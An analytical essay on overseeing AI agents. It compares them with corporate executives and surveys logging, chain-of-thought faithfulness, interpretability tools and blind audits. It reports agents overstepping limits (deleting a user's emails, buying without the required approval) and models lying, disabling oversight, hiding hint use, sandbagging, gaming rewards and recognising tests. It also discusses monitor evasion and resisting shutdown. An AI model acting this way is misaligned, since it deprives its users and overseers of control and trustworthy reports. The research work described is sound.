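But a limit that stops a $24 million book won't stop a small mistake. Desai and Riedl mention a *Washington Post* reporter for whom OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for a total of $31.43. The agent was supposed to ask before any significant purchase, but the reporter says it didn't. The reporter learned of the purchase from a card notification.

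Limits are also less effective when the agent has broad access. Desai and Riedl discuss OpenClaw, an agent that can run any command its user could type. They describe how one OpenClaw agent ignored the instructions of its user, a security researcher at Meta, and deleted her emails. They expect passwords and identity checks to stop such agents from doing much harm through outside services. But these safeguards help less within the user's own accounts, where the agent already has the credentials.

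Desai and Riedl suggest that agents explain themselves before doing anything irreversible, so that people can catch mistakes that no fixed limit would. Suppose a person in a hurry tells an agent to get a document to another city by nine the next morning, without mentioning cost. The agent could choose the postal service for $75 or FedEx for $150. If it first explains that it chose FedEx because the job sounded urgent and had no price limit, the person can set one. Desai and Riedl caution that such an explanation may not reflect how the model made its choice, and that it can give people a false sense of comfort.

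Desai and Riedl are less optimistic about whether the agent will serve its user. Marla might ask for a record player under $450 and get one for $350, without learning that another shop sells the same model for $300 and pays the agent's maker no commission. The agent obeyed her instruction, so checking its conduct against that instruction would not reveal the problem. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks the deploying company's instructions above the user's. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an agent would, in the legal sense, work for the company. They want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user, as agency law already requires of human agents. Until developers do, the case for easier oversight is much stronger for a deployer than for a user like Marla.

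### Ordinary software review

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks companies already know most of what they need to about supervising agents. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he describes trying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked his permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what the commands would do or why they were needed, and he soon gave blanket permission for many of them. So approving each step failed even though he was willing to oversee the agent and the job was fairly modest.

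He found it more useful that Claude Code could reach only the files in the folder where it was working. Other coding agents go further and run in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer with no access to anything else. These limits follow what security engineers call the principle of least privilege, which is to give each worker only the access the job requires. The principle is awkward to apply to employees, who do many different jobs in a week and whose needs nobody can predict. But a company can start a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task needs. If the work is bad, the company can delete the copy and try again.

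The agent's code then must pass the checks that many companies already use for human programmers. Automatic tests look for faults, an experienced developer reviews the change and may reject it, and the company releases it to perhaps one percent of users first. A record of every change lets programmers undo a bad one quickly. Lee expects agents to make these checks easier, because they write tests well and leave programmers more time for review.

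Lee sees the same pattern outside software. Before a company builds a factory, one person draws up a plan and others criticise it, which is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing from approving. An agent might one day draw the blueprint in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build, so a week of review would add little delay. However clever the agent was, the chief executive might also realise on seeing the blueprint that she had left something out of her instructions.

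Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues warned in 2024 that competition might push companies to check AI decisions less. Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work much faster with less checking, but choose not to because a serious mistake would cost them more. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but he acknowledges that a video game start-up might skip review altogether.

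The argument fits work that somebody can inspect before it takes effect and undo afterwards, such as code, blueprints and legal drafts. A payment or an email to a customer takes effect at once, so the deployer has to add a review stage like the one software companies already have. The reviewer must also understand the work, and Manheim and Homewood doubted that even a program's maintainers always do.

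Lee accepts that agents might scheme. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave models conflicting goals and found that they sometimes lied to users or tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them. Lee replies that organisations have long dealt with people who have ulterior motives. A reader objected below the article that a sandbox fails if the agent can hack its way out, and approval fails if the agent can talk people into approving. Lee does not really believe in superintelligence, and his confidence seems to depend on that. Overseers should rely less on a sandbox alone as agents become more capable.

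### Ten thousand fast copies

A company might run ten thousand copies of an agent, each thinking fifty times as fast as a person, and together they would do roughly as much thinking as half a million people. An optimist can reply that the chief executive of Google already can't follow most of what his employees do. Human employees also prepare for interviews, flatter their bosses, bluff about their work and sometimes cheat when they don't expect to get caught. Companies manage these problems with imperfect remedies, and a developer can test and alter an AI agent in ways that no employer can alter an employee. It is also legally much simpler to stop using an agent than to fire a person.

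A pessimist can answer that the remedies don't work so well on people. Nonprofits often drift from their original mission as they grow, and a workforce that thinks fifty times as fast could drift much sooner. The optimist may reply that speed is not so different from size, and some companies and governments already have a hundred times as many staff as others. This reply is only partly convincing, because an organisation that hires more staff usually hires more managers too, whereas speeding up the agents doesn't speed up the people who oversee them.

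### What it is worth to see what an agent does

Economists use a hidden-action model to study a principal who can't directly see whether the agent is making an effort. The model shows why observation is valuable. The numbers below are hypothetical.

The agent can work hard or shirk. Working hard costs it 10, in the same units as its pay, and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The principal pays a bonus, b, if the job succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the agent shirks, the principal finds out with probability q and withholds the bonus. An agent that works hard can expect 0.8b − 10, and one that shirks can expect 0.5(1 − q)b. For hard work to pay at least as well as shirking, the bonus must be at least:

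b = 10 / (0.8 − 0.5(1 − q))

With this bonus, a hard-working agent expects to gain 0.8b − 10 after the cost of its effort. This gain is its agency rent, the amount it gets beyond the pay needed to hire it because the principal cannot fully observe the agent.

| Chance of detecting shirking (q) | Smallest sufficient bonus | Expected pay | Agency rent | Value of success at which effort is worth paying for |
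|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 | 33.3 |

In Rauba and colleagues' gold mine, the employer can't watch the worker, so q = 0. Even catching only half the shirking removes almost three-quarters of the rent. Detection also makes hard work worth paying for on less valuable jobs, as the last column shows. Hard work adds 0.3 to the chance of success, so the principal will pay for it only if 0.3 times the value of success covers the expected pay. A job worth 60 would justify the effort, but a principal who can't detect shirking won't pay for it.

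In terms of this model, the optimists claim that q can be higher for AI agents than for executives because the scaffold logs every request. But somebody still has to read the log and recognise bad work.

The model assumes that the agent responds to pay. If it doesn't, detection still lets a deployer reject bad work or stop the agent, but the rents in the table no longer measure the value of detection. The model also treats q as fixed, but an agent that could edit its own logs, or behave well only when it recognised a check, could lower q, and the overseer might still believe it was high.

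## The case that AI agents are harder to oversee than executives

Pessimists can accept that an AI agent leaves better records than an executive. In *Governing AI Agents*, published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2026, the law professor Noam Kolt lists much the same advantages as the optimists do. But employers also rely on incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt doubts that any of these will work well on an AI agent.

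One of his examples is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI agent receives $100,000 and an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may sell, to whom, or how it may advertise. The owner could easily measure the profit but would find it much harder to tell whether the agent had misled customers to earn it.

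### Incentives for something that doesn't want money

Bonuses and share plans work only on an agent that wants money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to.

Somebody could try to build an agent that did want money, but Kolt warns against this, using an argument from the philosopher Matthew Oliver. An AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, so its makers would have created the problem that agency law is meant to solve. Suppose the retail agent kept 5 percent of the profit to spend on computing for itself. It would have a reason to overstate the profit, to gamble with the owner's money because it would share the gains but not the losses, and to stop the owner from replacing it.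 Executives have these reasons too, but companies put up with them because any executive they hire will have interests of their own.

Oliver's warning applies to AI agents of any generation. The premise that they have no self-interest is less secure, because it depends on what training produces. Kolt himself describes the evidence of self-interest in current agents as limited but growing. If an agent did pick up aims that nobody intended, its principal would face a conflict of interest without knowing what to offer the agent, whereas money is usually a good guess with an executive. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that principals who want to change an AI agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as a person would.

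Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. A disloyal chief executive may be able to do the job, whereas an AI agent often fails because it can't, especially when the situation is unlike anything in its training data. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example from 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked for them, and once offered to deliver products in person. It lost money over the month. A bonus would not have helped, because the agent didn't recognise that its customers were exploiting it.

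This point about incompetence partly reflects the agents available at the time. Kolt wrote that agents could not yet arrange an overseas holiday from start to finish, and one of his main examples is AutoGPT, a 2023 agent that he calls rudimentary. Anthropic repeated its experiment some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Agents can evidently improve quickly and still fail in unfamiliar settings. As they improve, more of their remaining failures will probably come from competently pursuing the wrong aim, as an executive might, and the lack of a good incentive will then matter more.

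Boards have to deal with honest incompetence too. They usually respond by replacing the chief executive, and a deployer can likewise replace an agent. But the new agent may be a copy of the same model, or a different model with the same weakness.

### Monitoring work that people do less well

Monitoring was difficult long before AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Kolt quotes, observed that a principal chooses an agent for his specialised knowledge, and so can never fully check his work. Sometimes nobody can check the work, as when an adviser recommends an investment that will take ten years to succeed or fail.

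The speed and scale of AI agents also make them harder to oversee. Copies of one agent can deal with millions of customers at once. If the retail agent changes 20,000 prices in a day, a person who spends ten seconds on each change would need about 56 hours to check them. Boards don't check prices either, but they can rely on managers and staff to notice most of the bad ones, and the retail agent may have replaced those people. Kolt doesn't measure how far overseers fall behind in practice. Still, this part of his argument doesn't depend on the models of early 2025, because any software is easy to copy and most software is fast.

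Even a slower agent would be hard to check if it were better at the job than its overseer. In a 2023 article that Kolt quotes, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a "basic tautological challenge" in asking people to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". Suppose the agent and an experienced pricing manager disagree about 100 prices, and the agent is right about 80 of them. If she always overrules it, she corrects 20 prices and spoils 80, and if she never does, her review changes nothing. She helps only if she can pick out enough of the 20 prices the agent got wrong, and her general skill at pricing won't be enough for that, because the agent has more of it.

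She may still have information that the agent lacks, as the accountant who rang the packaging supplier did. Some work is also easier to check than to do. A programmer may be able to test whether code works even if they could never have written it. The difficulty that Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe is therefore greatest for matters of judgement, such as whether a marketing plan is wise. It applies to AI in general and gets worse as agents get better. Directors face a milder version whenever they assess a chief executive who knows the business better than they do.

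Kolt also worries that a human agent's duty to keep the principal informed is hard to apply to AI agents, because it isn't clear what an AI agent "knows" or how anyone would establish that it had reported its knowledge accurately. Gabison and Xian add that models can learn habits in training that make their reports less reliable, such as sycophancy, or giving the answer that the person judging it would prefer. They acknowledge that the legal problems they discuss are partly hypothetical, since AI agents were not yet in mass use when they wrote.

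According to Kolt, current agents are black boxes in two senses. Researchers trying to understand how language models work had mostly studied "toy models" much smaller than commercial ones, and outsiders had little information about how the leading companies designed and tested their systems. The claim about toy models rests on papers from 2022 and 2023 in a young field, so it is the part of his case most likely to go out of date. Outsiders lack information for business and legal reasons, and a government could change that by requiring companies to disclose more.

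The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues think its oversight provisions suit AI agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. They also argue that the Act assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that intermittent checks don't equip regulators to step in when an agent goes wrong. For example, an inspector who had watched the improved vending machine system in Anthropic's offices would have had little warning of the live fish.

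Kolt calls using AI agents to monitor other agents promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways. Even perfect monitoring would only find problems, so the principal would still need a way to act on them.

### Penalties and shutdown

Desai and Riedl point out that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software. Kolt doubts that fines, prison or public disgrace would deter an AI agent that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. He also warns against building an agent that does value its freedom, since it would have a reason to resist being shut down.

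AI agents' indifference to punishment will probably persist in later systems. It matters less than it would in a person, because a developer can retrain a model without relying on the threat of punishment. Kolt also mentions some objections in his footnotes. One is that other artificial legal persons, such as corporations, pose a similar problem, yet the law still penalises them. Another is that AI companies may care a great deal about their reputations and could train their agents accordingly.

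The people around the agent can fear a penalty, and Kolt wants the law to hold them liable according to how well they could have prevented the harm and whether they can pay for it. He warns that ordinary agency law could have the opposite effect, because a principal who has less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for the agent's wrongs. Oliver points out that a company could then protect itself by not controlling its AI agent. *Caremark* avoids this problem for directors, at least in principle, because a board that makes no attempt at oversight is at greater risk of liability than one that tries and fails.

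The principal can still end the relationship with an AI agent by shutting it down. Kolt expects this to be costly if a company depends on the agent, and perhaps impossible if the agent can resist. The deployer can reduce the cost by keeping a second supplier or a few people who still know how to do the work. Whether the agent can resist depends on the model and on the agent's access to the systems used to shut it down.

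Shutdown also comes too late for some actions, even when it works perfectly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine's actions are too fast and irrevocable for anyone to intervene, people had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. The retail agent's owner can stop it and restore yesterday's price list, but may still have to honour 3,000 orders placed at the wrong prices. Firing a chief executive doesn't undo a bad merger either, which is one reason the board has to approve a merger beforehand.

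An AI agent may also have started other agents, and the owner may have to stop each of them. The common law generally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. A deployer could enforce a stricter rule on an AI agent by denying it permission to start others.

### Whether economists' models apply at all

Kolt uses agency theory mainly to identify problems. In 2019 several writers debated whether the theory also shows how bad those problems could get. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, while people gradually lose control of where society is heading. In the worst version, some systems seek influence for its own sake, and people can't recover when many of them fail together.

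The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He took Christiano to be predicting an agency failure so large that people would be far worse off than before they had such capable agents, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems that supported this. Hanson expects losses from agency problems to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agents' work. Leaving wages aside, suppose agents do work worth $100 and agency problems cost the principal $10. If better agents do work worth $200, the problems should cost about $20, and the principal's gain would double from $90 to about $180. The principal would be worse off than with no agents only if the losses exceeded $200.

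According to Hanson, the literature has found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, results that depend partly on luck, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but not greater intelligence. Most models assume that agents reason perfectly and still predict modest agency rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. He thinks people who believe AI agents are radically different should have to show why.

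Hanson's list doesn't clearly favour either side when applied to AI agents. Copies of a model are easy to replace, which should help the principal. But ten thousand copies of one model might coordinate more easily than ten thousand employees, and much of the reasoning inside a model is hidden from everyone.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong responded to the example of the young monarch with historical cases. Edward V of England was a child when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions punish the worst abuses. So Hanson's conclusion holds for AI agents only if institutions or rivals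 can stop them from abusing their power, and Armstrong doesn't think anyone can count on that.

Armstrong chose examples in which the agent betrayed the ruler, so they don't show how often this happens. A commenter on his article suggested comparing how often child rulers and adult rulers lose their thrones, since the gap in ability between ruler and minister is larger for a child. Armstrong gives no such figures. His examples do show that an agent can take everything from a principal, which a model of bonuses and effort won't predict.

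Another comment there makes a stronger objection to Hanson. If every agent in a model reasons perfectly, the model can't show what happens when agents become smarter, so we learn very little from the fact that economists haven't found smarter agents to be more troublesome. Few models give the agent better judgement than the principal. Most also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so the agent can't do something the principal never thought of.

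The results also depend on details such as whether the principal can fine the agent. In the hidden-action model of the previous section, the agency rent of 16.7 disappears if the principal fines the agent 16.7 for each failure and cuts the bonus for success to 16.7. Agency rents are also a narrow measure of harm, because they count only what the agent gains from the job itself. They leave out any damage the agent could do by later using those gains against the principal.

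Hanson has answered objections like these in online comments. He says human principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so economists would have had good reason to add this unawareness to their models if it explained many real failures. He thinks anyone who believes it matters more for AI should build a model that shows this. He also considers doubtful assumptions a generic complaint about economic models, because people could make it about any theory in any field.

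Hanson is right that a simplified theory can still be useful, but this simplification removes the difference in ability that the two sides are arguing about. The existing models therefore provide no evidence on whether that difference is dangerous. Experiments on AI agents would be more informative. In a 2023 study, Phelps and Ranson gave agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents based on both models sometimes put other objectives ahead of their principal's. This shows that conflicts between principal and agent can arise with AI, though these language models are old and the task involved nothing close to a catastrophe.

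Armstrong's condition often holds for an ordinary deployer. A bank can refuse the invoice agent's payment, a court can hear the supplier's complaint, and a rival developer can offer a replacement. While those protections are in place, Hanson's guess that losses grow in line with the work is reasonable. Hanson also thought in 2019 that it was too early to work on the problem, because nobody yet knew the details of powerful AI. That advice is out of date now that companies use AI agents to write software and run parts of their business.

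## Whether looking inside an agent shows what it is doing

Kolt called AI agents black boxes partly because interpretability researchers had mostly studied models much smaller than commercial ones. Researchers have since found ways to read some of what happens inside large commercial models. If those readings are reliable, a developer is much better placed to oversee an agent than an outside director is to oversee management, because the director mostly reads what management has written for the board.

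Inspection means examining a model's internal activations, written reasoning (its chain of thought) or logs, rather than judging its results. Suppose the invoice agent sends $9,000 to the wrong account. The log shows the payment and the steps before it. The chain of thought may include a reason. The activations are the numbers the model computed to produce each word. An overseer who wants to know why the agent paid the wrong account has to infer the cause from these records, and each can mislead her in a different way.

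### What the logs leave out

An overseer can read the scaffold's log line by line or search it for specific actions, such as every payment to a new account. The log is good evidence of what the agent did, as long as the agent can't edit it.

A log of actions doesn't record reasons. One agent might pay the wrong account because it misread a digit, and another because it followed a forged letter. If the log lists only requests, the two runs look the same. To tell them apart, the overseer needs the text each model received, including the letter. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that the system's operator can in principle see these inputs but may choose not to store them, to protect users' privacy.

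A log may also cover only part of the job. A service that an agent uses receives only the requests sent to it, so the bank sees a request to pay $9,000 and nothing else. If the agent starts another agent through a different account, that agent's actions may end up in a log that nobody thinks to check. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there was no method for determining when an agent had done this. They suggest giving agents identifiers, so that a bank could tell which agent made a payment and investigators could connect the records.

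Chan and colleagues compare such measures to the audits, company reports and meetings that shareholders use to monitor managers. The comparison is fair, but an agent's log is more detailed than anything shareholders get, and often longer than anyone has time to read.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

The chain of thought is the easiest record to read because it is mostly in ordinary language. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Training doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The model uses its earlier reasoning to produce the next word, but it also uses everything else in its context, and it can respond to something there without mentioning it.

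Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, this time with a hint that points to one of the answers.
3. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran this test in 2025 and compares the hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. According to a summary of the study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude's rate was 44 percent lower than on the easier set, and R1's was 32 percent lower. The researchers concluded that reading chains of thought was unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably,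 at least where the model can do the task without reasoning in writing.

That condition matters for AI agents. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything first, so its chain of thought can leave out the hint without changing the answer. An agent that spends hours tracing duplicate invoices probably has to write down most of its working, so it would be harder to leave out the step that mattered.

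In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash was the least faithful, at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the most, at 89.9 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Across all the models, faithfulness was 53.9 percent for hints that invited sycophancy. If the agent approves a bill because the accountant remarks that it looks fine to her, its chain of thought might mention her remark only about half the time.

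These studies do not establish that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because they tested different models and their results depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Still, the gap between the best and worst models is about 50 points, which is probably too large for differences in scoring to explain.

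In a simple keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts also showed signs that the model had noticed the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The gap could also arise because answers are short, nobody asked the models to list their influences, and a keyword search counts a hint that the model mentions only to dismiss it. Whatever the explanation, someone who can read only the answer misses most of these signs.

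### Useful without being complete

An overseer can use a chain of thought that isn't fully faithful. If the invoice agent writes that it will split a payment in two to stay under the approval limit, she has learned what she needs to know, even if the text leaves out other influences on its decision. Monitorability is researchers' term for how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning or actions.

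*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitorability of a model's written reasoning into two parts that another AI model can score. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, found high monitorability in several leading models on difficult benchmarks.

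This result is compatible with the low rates in the hint tests. A model that took its answer from a hint can still write a sound argument for that answer, which will score well on legibility and coverage. An executive can likewise give the board a good business case for buying a friend's company. Emmons and colleagues describe their scores as a measure of monitorability by default, which doesn't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

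They warn that changes in training or model design could make chains of thought less useful. Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can make the reasoning less informative, much as managers may stop writing candid memos if the memos get them into trouble.

### A step backwards in 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable broadly deployed model to date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

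The main reason, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is that Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, are more often empty or nearly empty, and often omit the evidence that a monitor would need. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of the same length from both models, Astra mostly matched the other model, except in two sets of tests. In one of these, on health questions, a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

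A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did consistently better with Astra than with Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was less informative. OpenAI attributes some of this to quirks of the tests, but it considers the improvement on the health questions real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often. An overseer who reads only the chain of thought would miss this evidence in the answer. Young's results point the other way, so it seems unwise to rely on either the chain of thought or the answer alone.

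OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. So Astra may be better behaved than Sol but also harder to check, which makes it harder to be sure that its behavior is better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

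The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same chance on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is even roughly right, agents can do more and more work without writing it down, which weakens the assumption that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. AISI could generally understand the reasoning that Astra did write, but found it more compressed and more often unclear than Sol's.

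Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might follow Astra's example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

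### Reading the numbers

A language model is a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes on a changed list. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations exactly, or recompute them later by running the saved text through the same model again.

The record is complete but nobody can read it directly. A director who received every neuron firing in the chief executive's brain would have the same trouble. Researchers have several tools for translating activations into something a person can use:

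- A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers train it on activations from, for example, honest and deceptive text, and it then gives new activations a score for deception.
- A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into thousands of features, such as one that is active when the text concerns regulation.
- An activation oracle is another language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language.

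Each tool can be wrong in a different way. A probe may respond to something that often accompanies deception in its training examples rather than to deception itself. The label on a feature is a person's or a model's guess about what the feature represents. An oracle can give a fluent but false answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It finds words that a model is disposed to output, whether or not it does. It works by measuring how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later output.

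Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text. A small change to it alters the last layer's activations at that position and at every later position, t′. For small changes, a table of derivatives describes the effect. The researchers average these tables over many positions and a thousand sample texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

They then apply the average to the activation they want to read:

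lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here, W_U is the table of numbers the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every word. Norm and softmax rescale the numbers, and the result is a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out words that the activation would tend to make the model output in many situations, not just in the text at hand.

When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

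Some of the other words would interest an overseer more. In tests of the model's alignment, "leverage" and "manipulation" came up even when the output did not explicitly mention either. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In another model, trained to exploit the biases of its scoring system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

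During tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model recognized it was being tested (evaluation awareness). When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously seemed harmless. This change in behavior is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the representations affected what the model did.

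For the invoice agent, the lens might show "fake" while the chain of thought reads "details match, proceed with payment". That would give the accountant good reason to hold the payment and call the supplier. But she couldn't tell from that one word whether it referred to the invoice or whether the model had taken the whole situation for a test.

She also couldn't treat a list without alarming words as proof that all was well. According to Gurnee and colleagues, most of what a model represents lies outside the part that the lens can read. The model can still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences when the readable part is suppressed, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. The basic version of the lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It is also easier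 to notice "secretly" in a model you have trained to write malicious code than to pick out the one important word when you don't know what is wrong.

### Searching for a flaw that someone else has planted

Blind audits test whether inspection works by having one team train a model to have a hidden flaw and another team try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored it and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of human investigators found the objective.

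A harder test at AISI went much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities in an evaluation. A team of three or four investigators received five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious.

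In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of five correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

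Probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model, but they also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. A developer may therefore be able to remove this kind of flaw without knowing which models have it. Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a general success rate, because the study had only one team of investigators and few models.

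Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

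| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5 percent |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0 percent |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2 percent |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6 percent |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9 percent |
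| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3 percent |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Five tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these five tools than with chat alone.

Tools that used activations helped much more with some behaviours than they did on average. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the investigator found this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. No tool that used activations helped to find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

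Often the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. When altered activations led a model to report faults it didn't have, the investigator wasted time pursuing them. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool finds and what an investigator can do with it may shrink as investigators improve. That is plausible, since Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

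Ten guesses is generous, and all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures how often an investigator finds a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a sound model. AISI's team failed because of such false positives. An overseer needs to know both rates, because a deployer who suspends a good agent every month will soon stop listening to the auditor.

### Whether real flaws look like planted ones

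The flaws that overseers most want to find arise by accident in training, and it isn't clear whether they are easier or harder to detect than flaws planted on purpose.

Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to think that planted flaws are easier to find. They trained each model briefly on a narrow subject, and other researchers have found that such training changes a small part of the model in a way that is fairly easy to read. A flaw that developed over the whole of training could be spread more widely. How researchers plant a flaw also makes a large difference. Models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

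Planted flaws could also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. AISI's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to underperform might have to work out when and how, and an overseer could read that reasoning in its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that such a model might also adapt to whatever the investigators tried.

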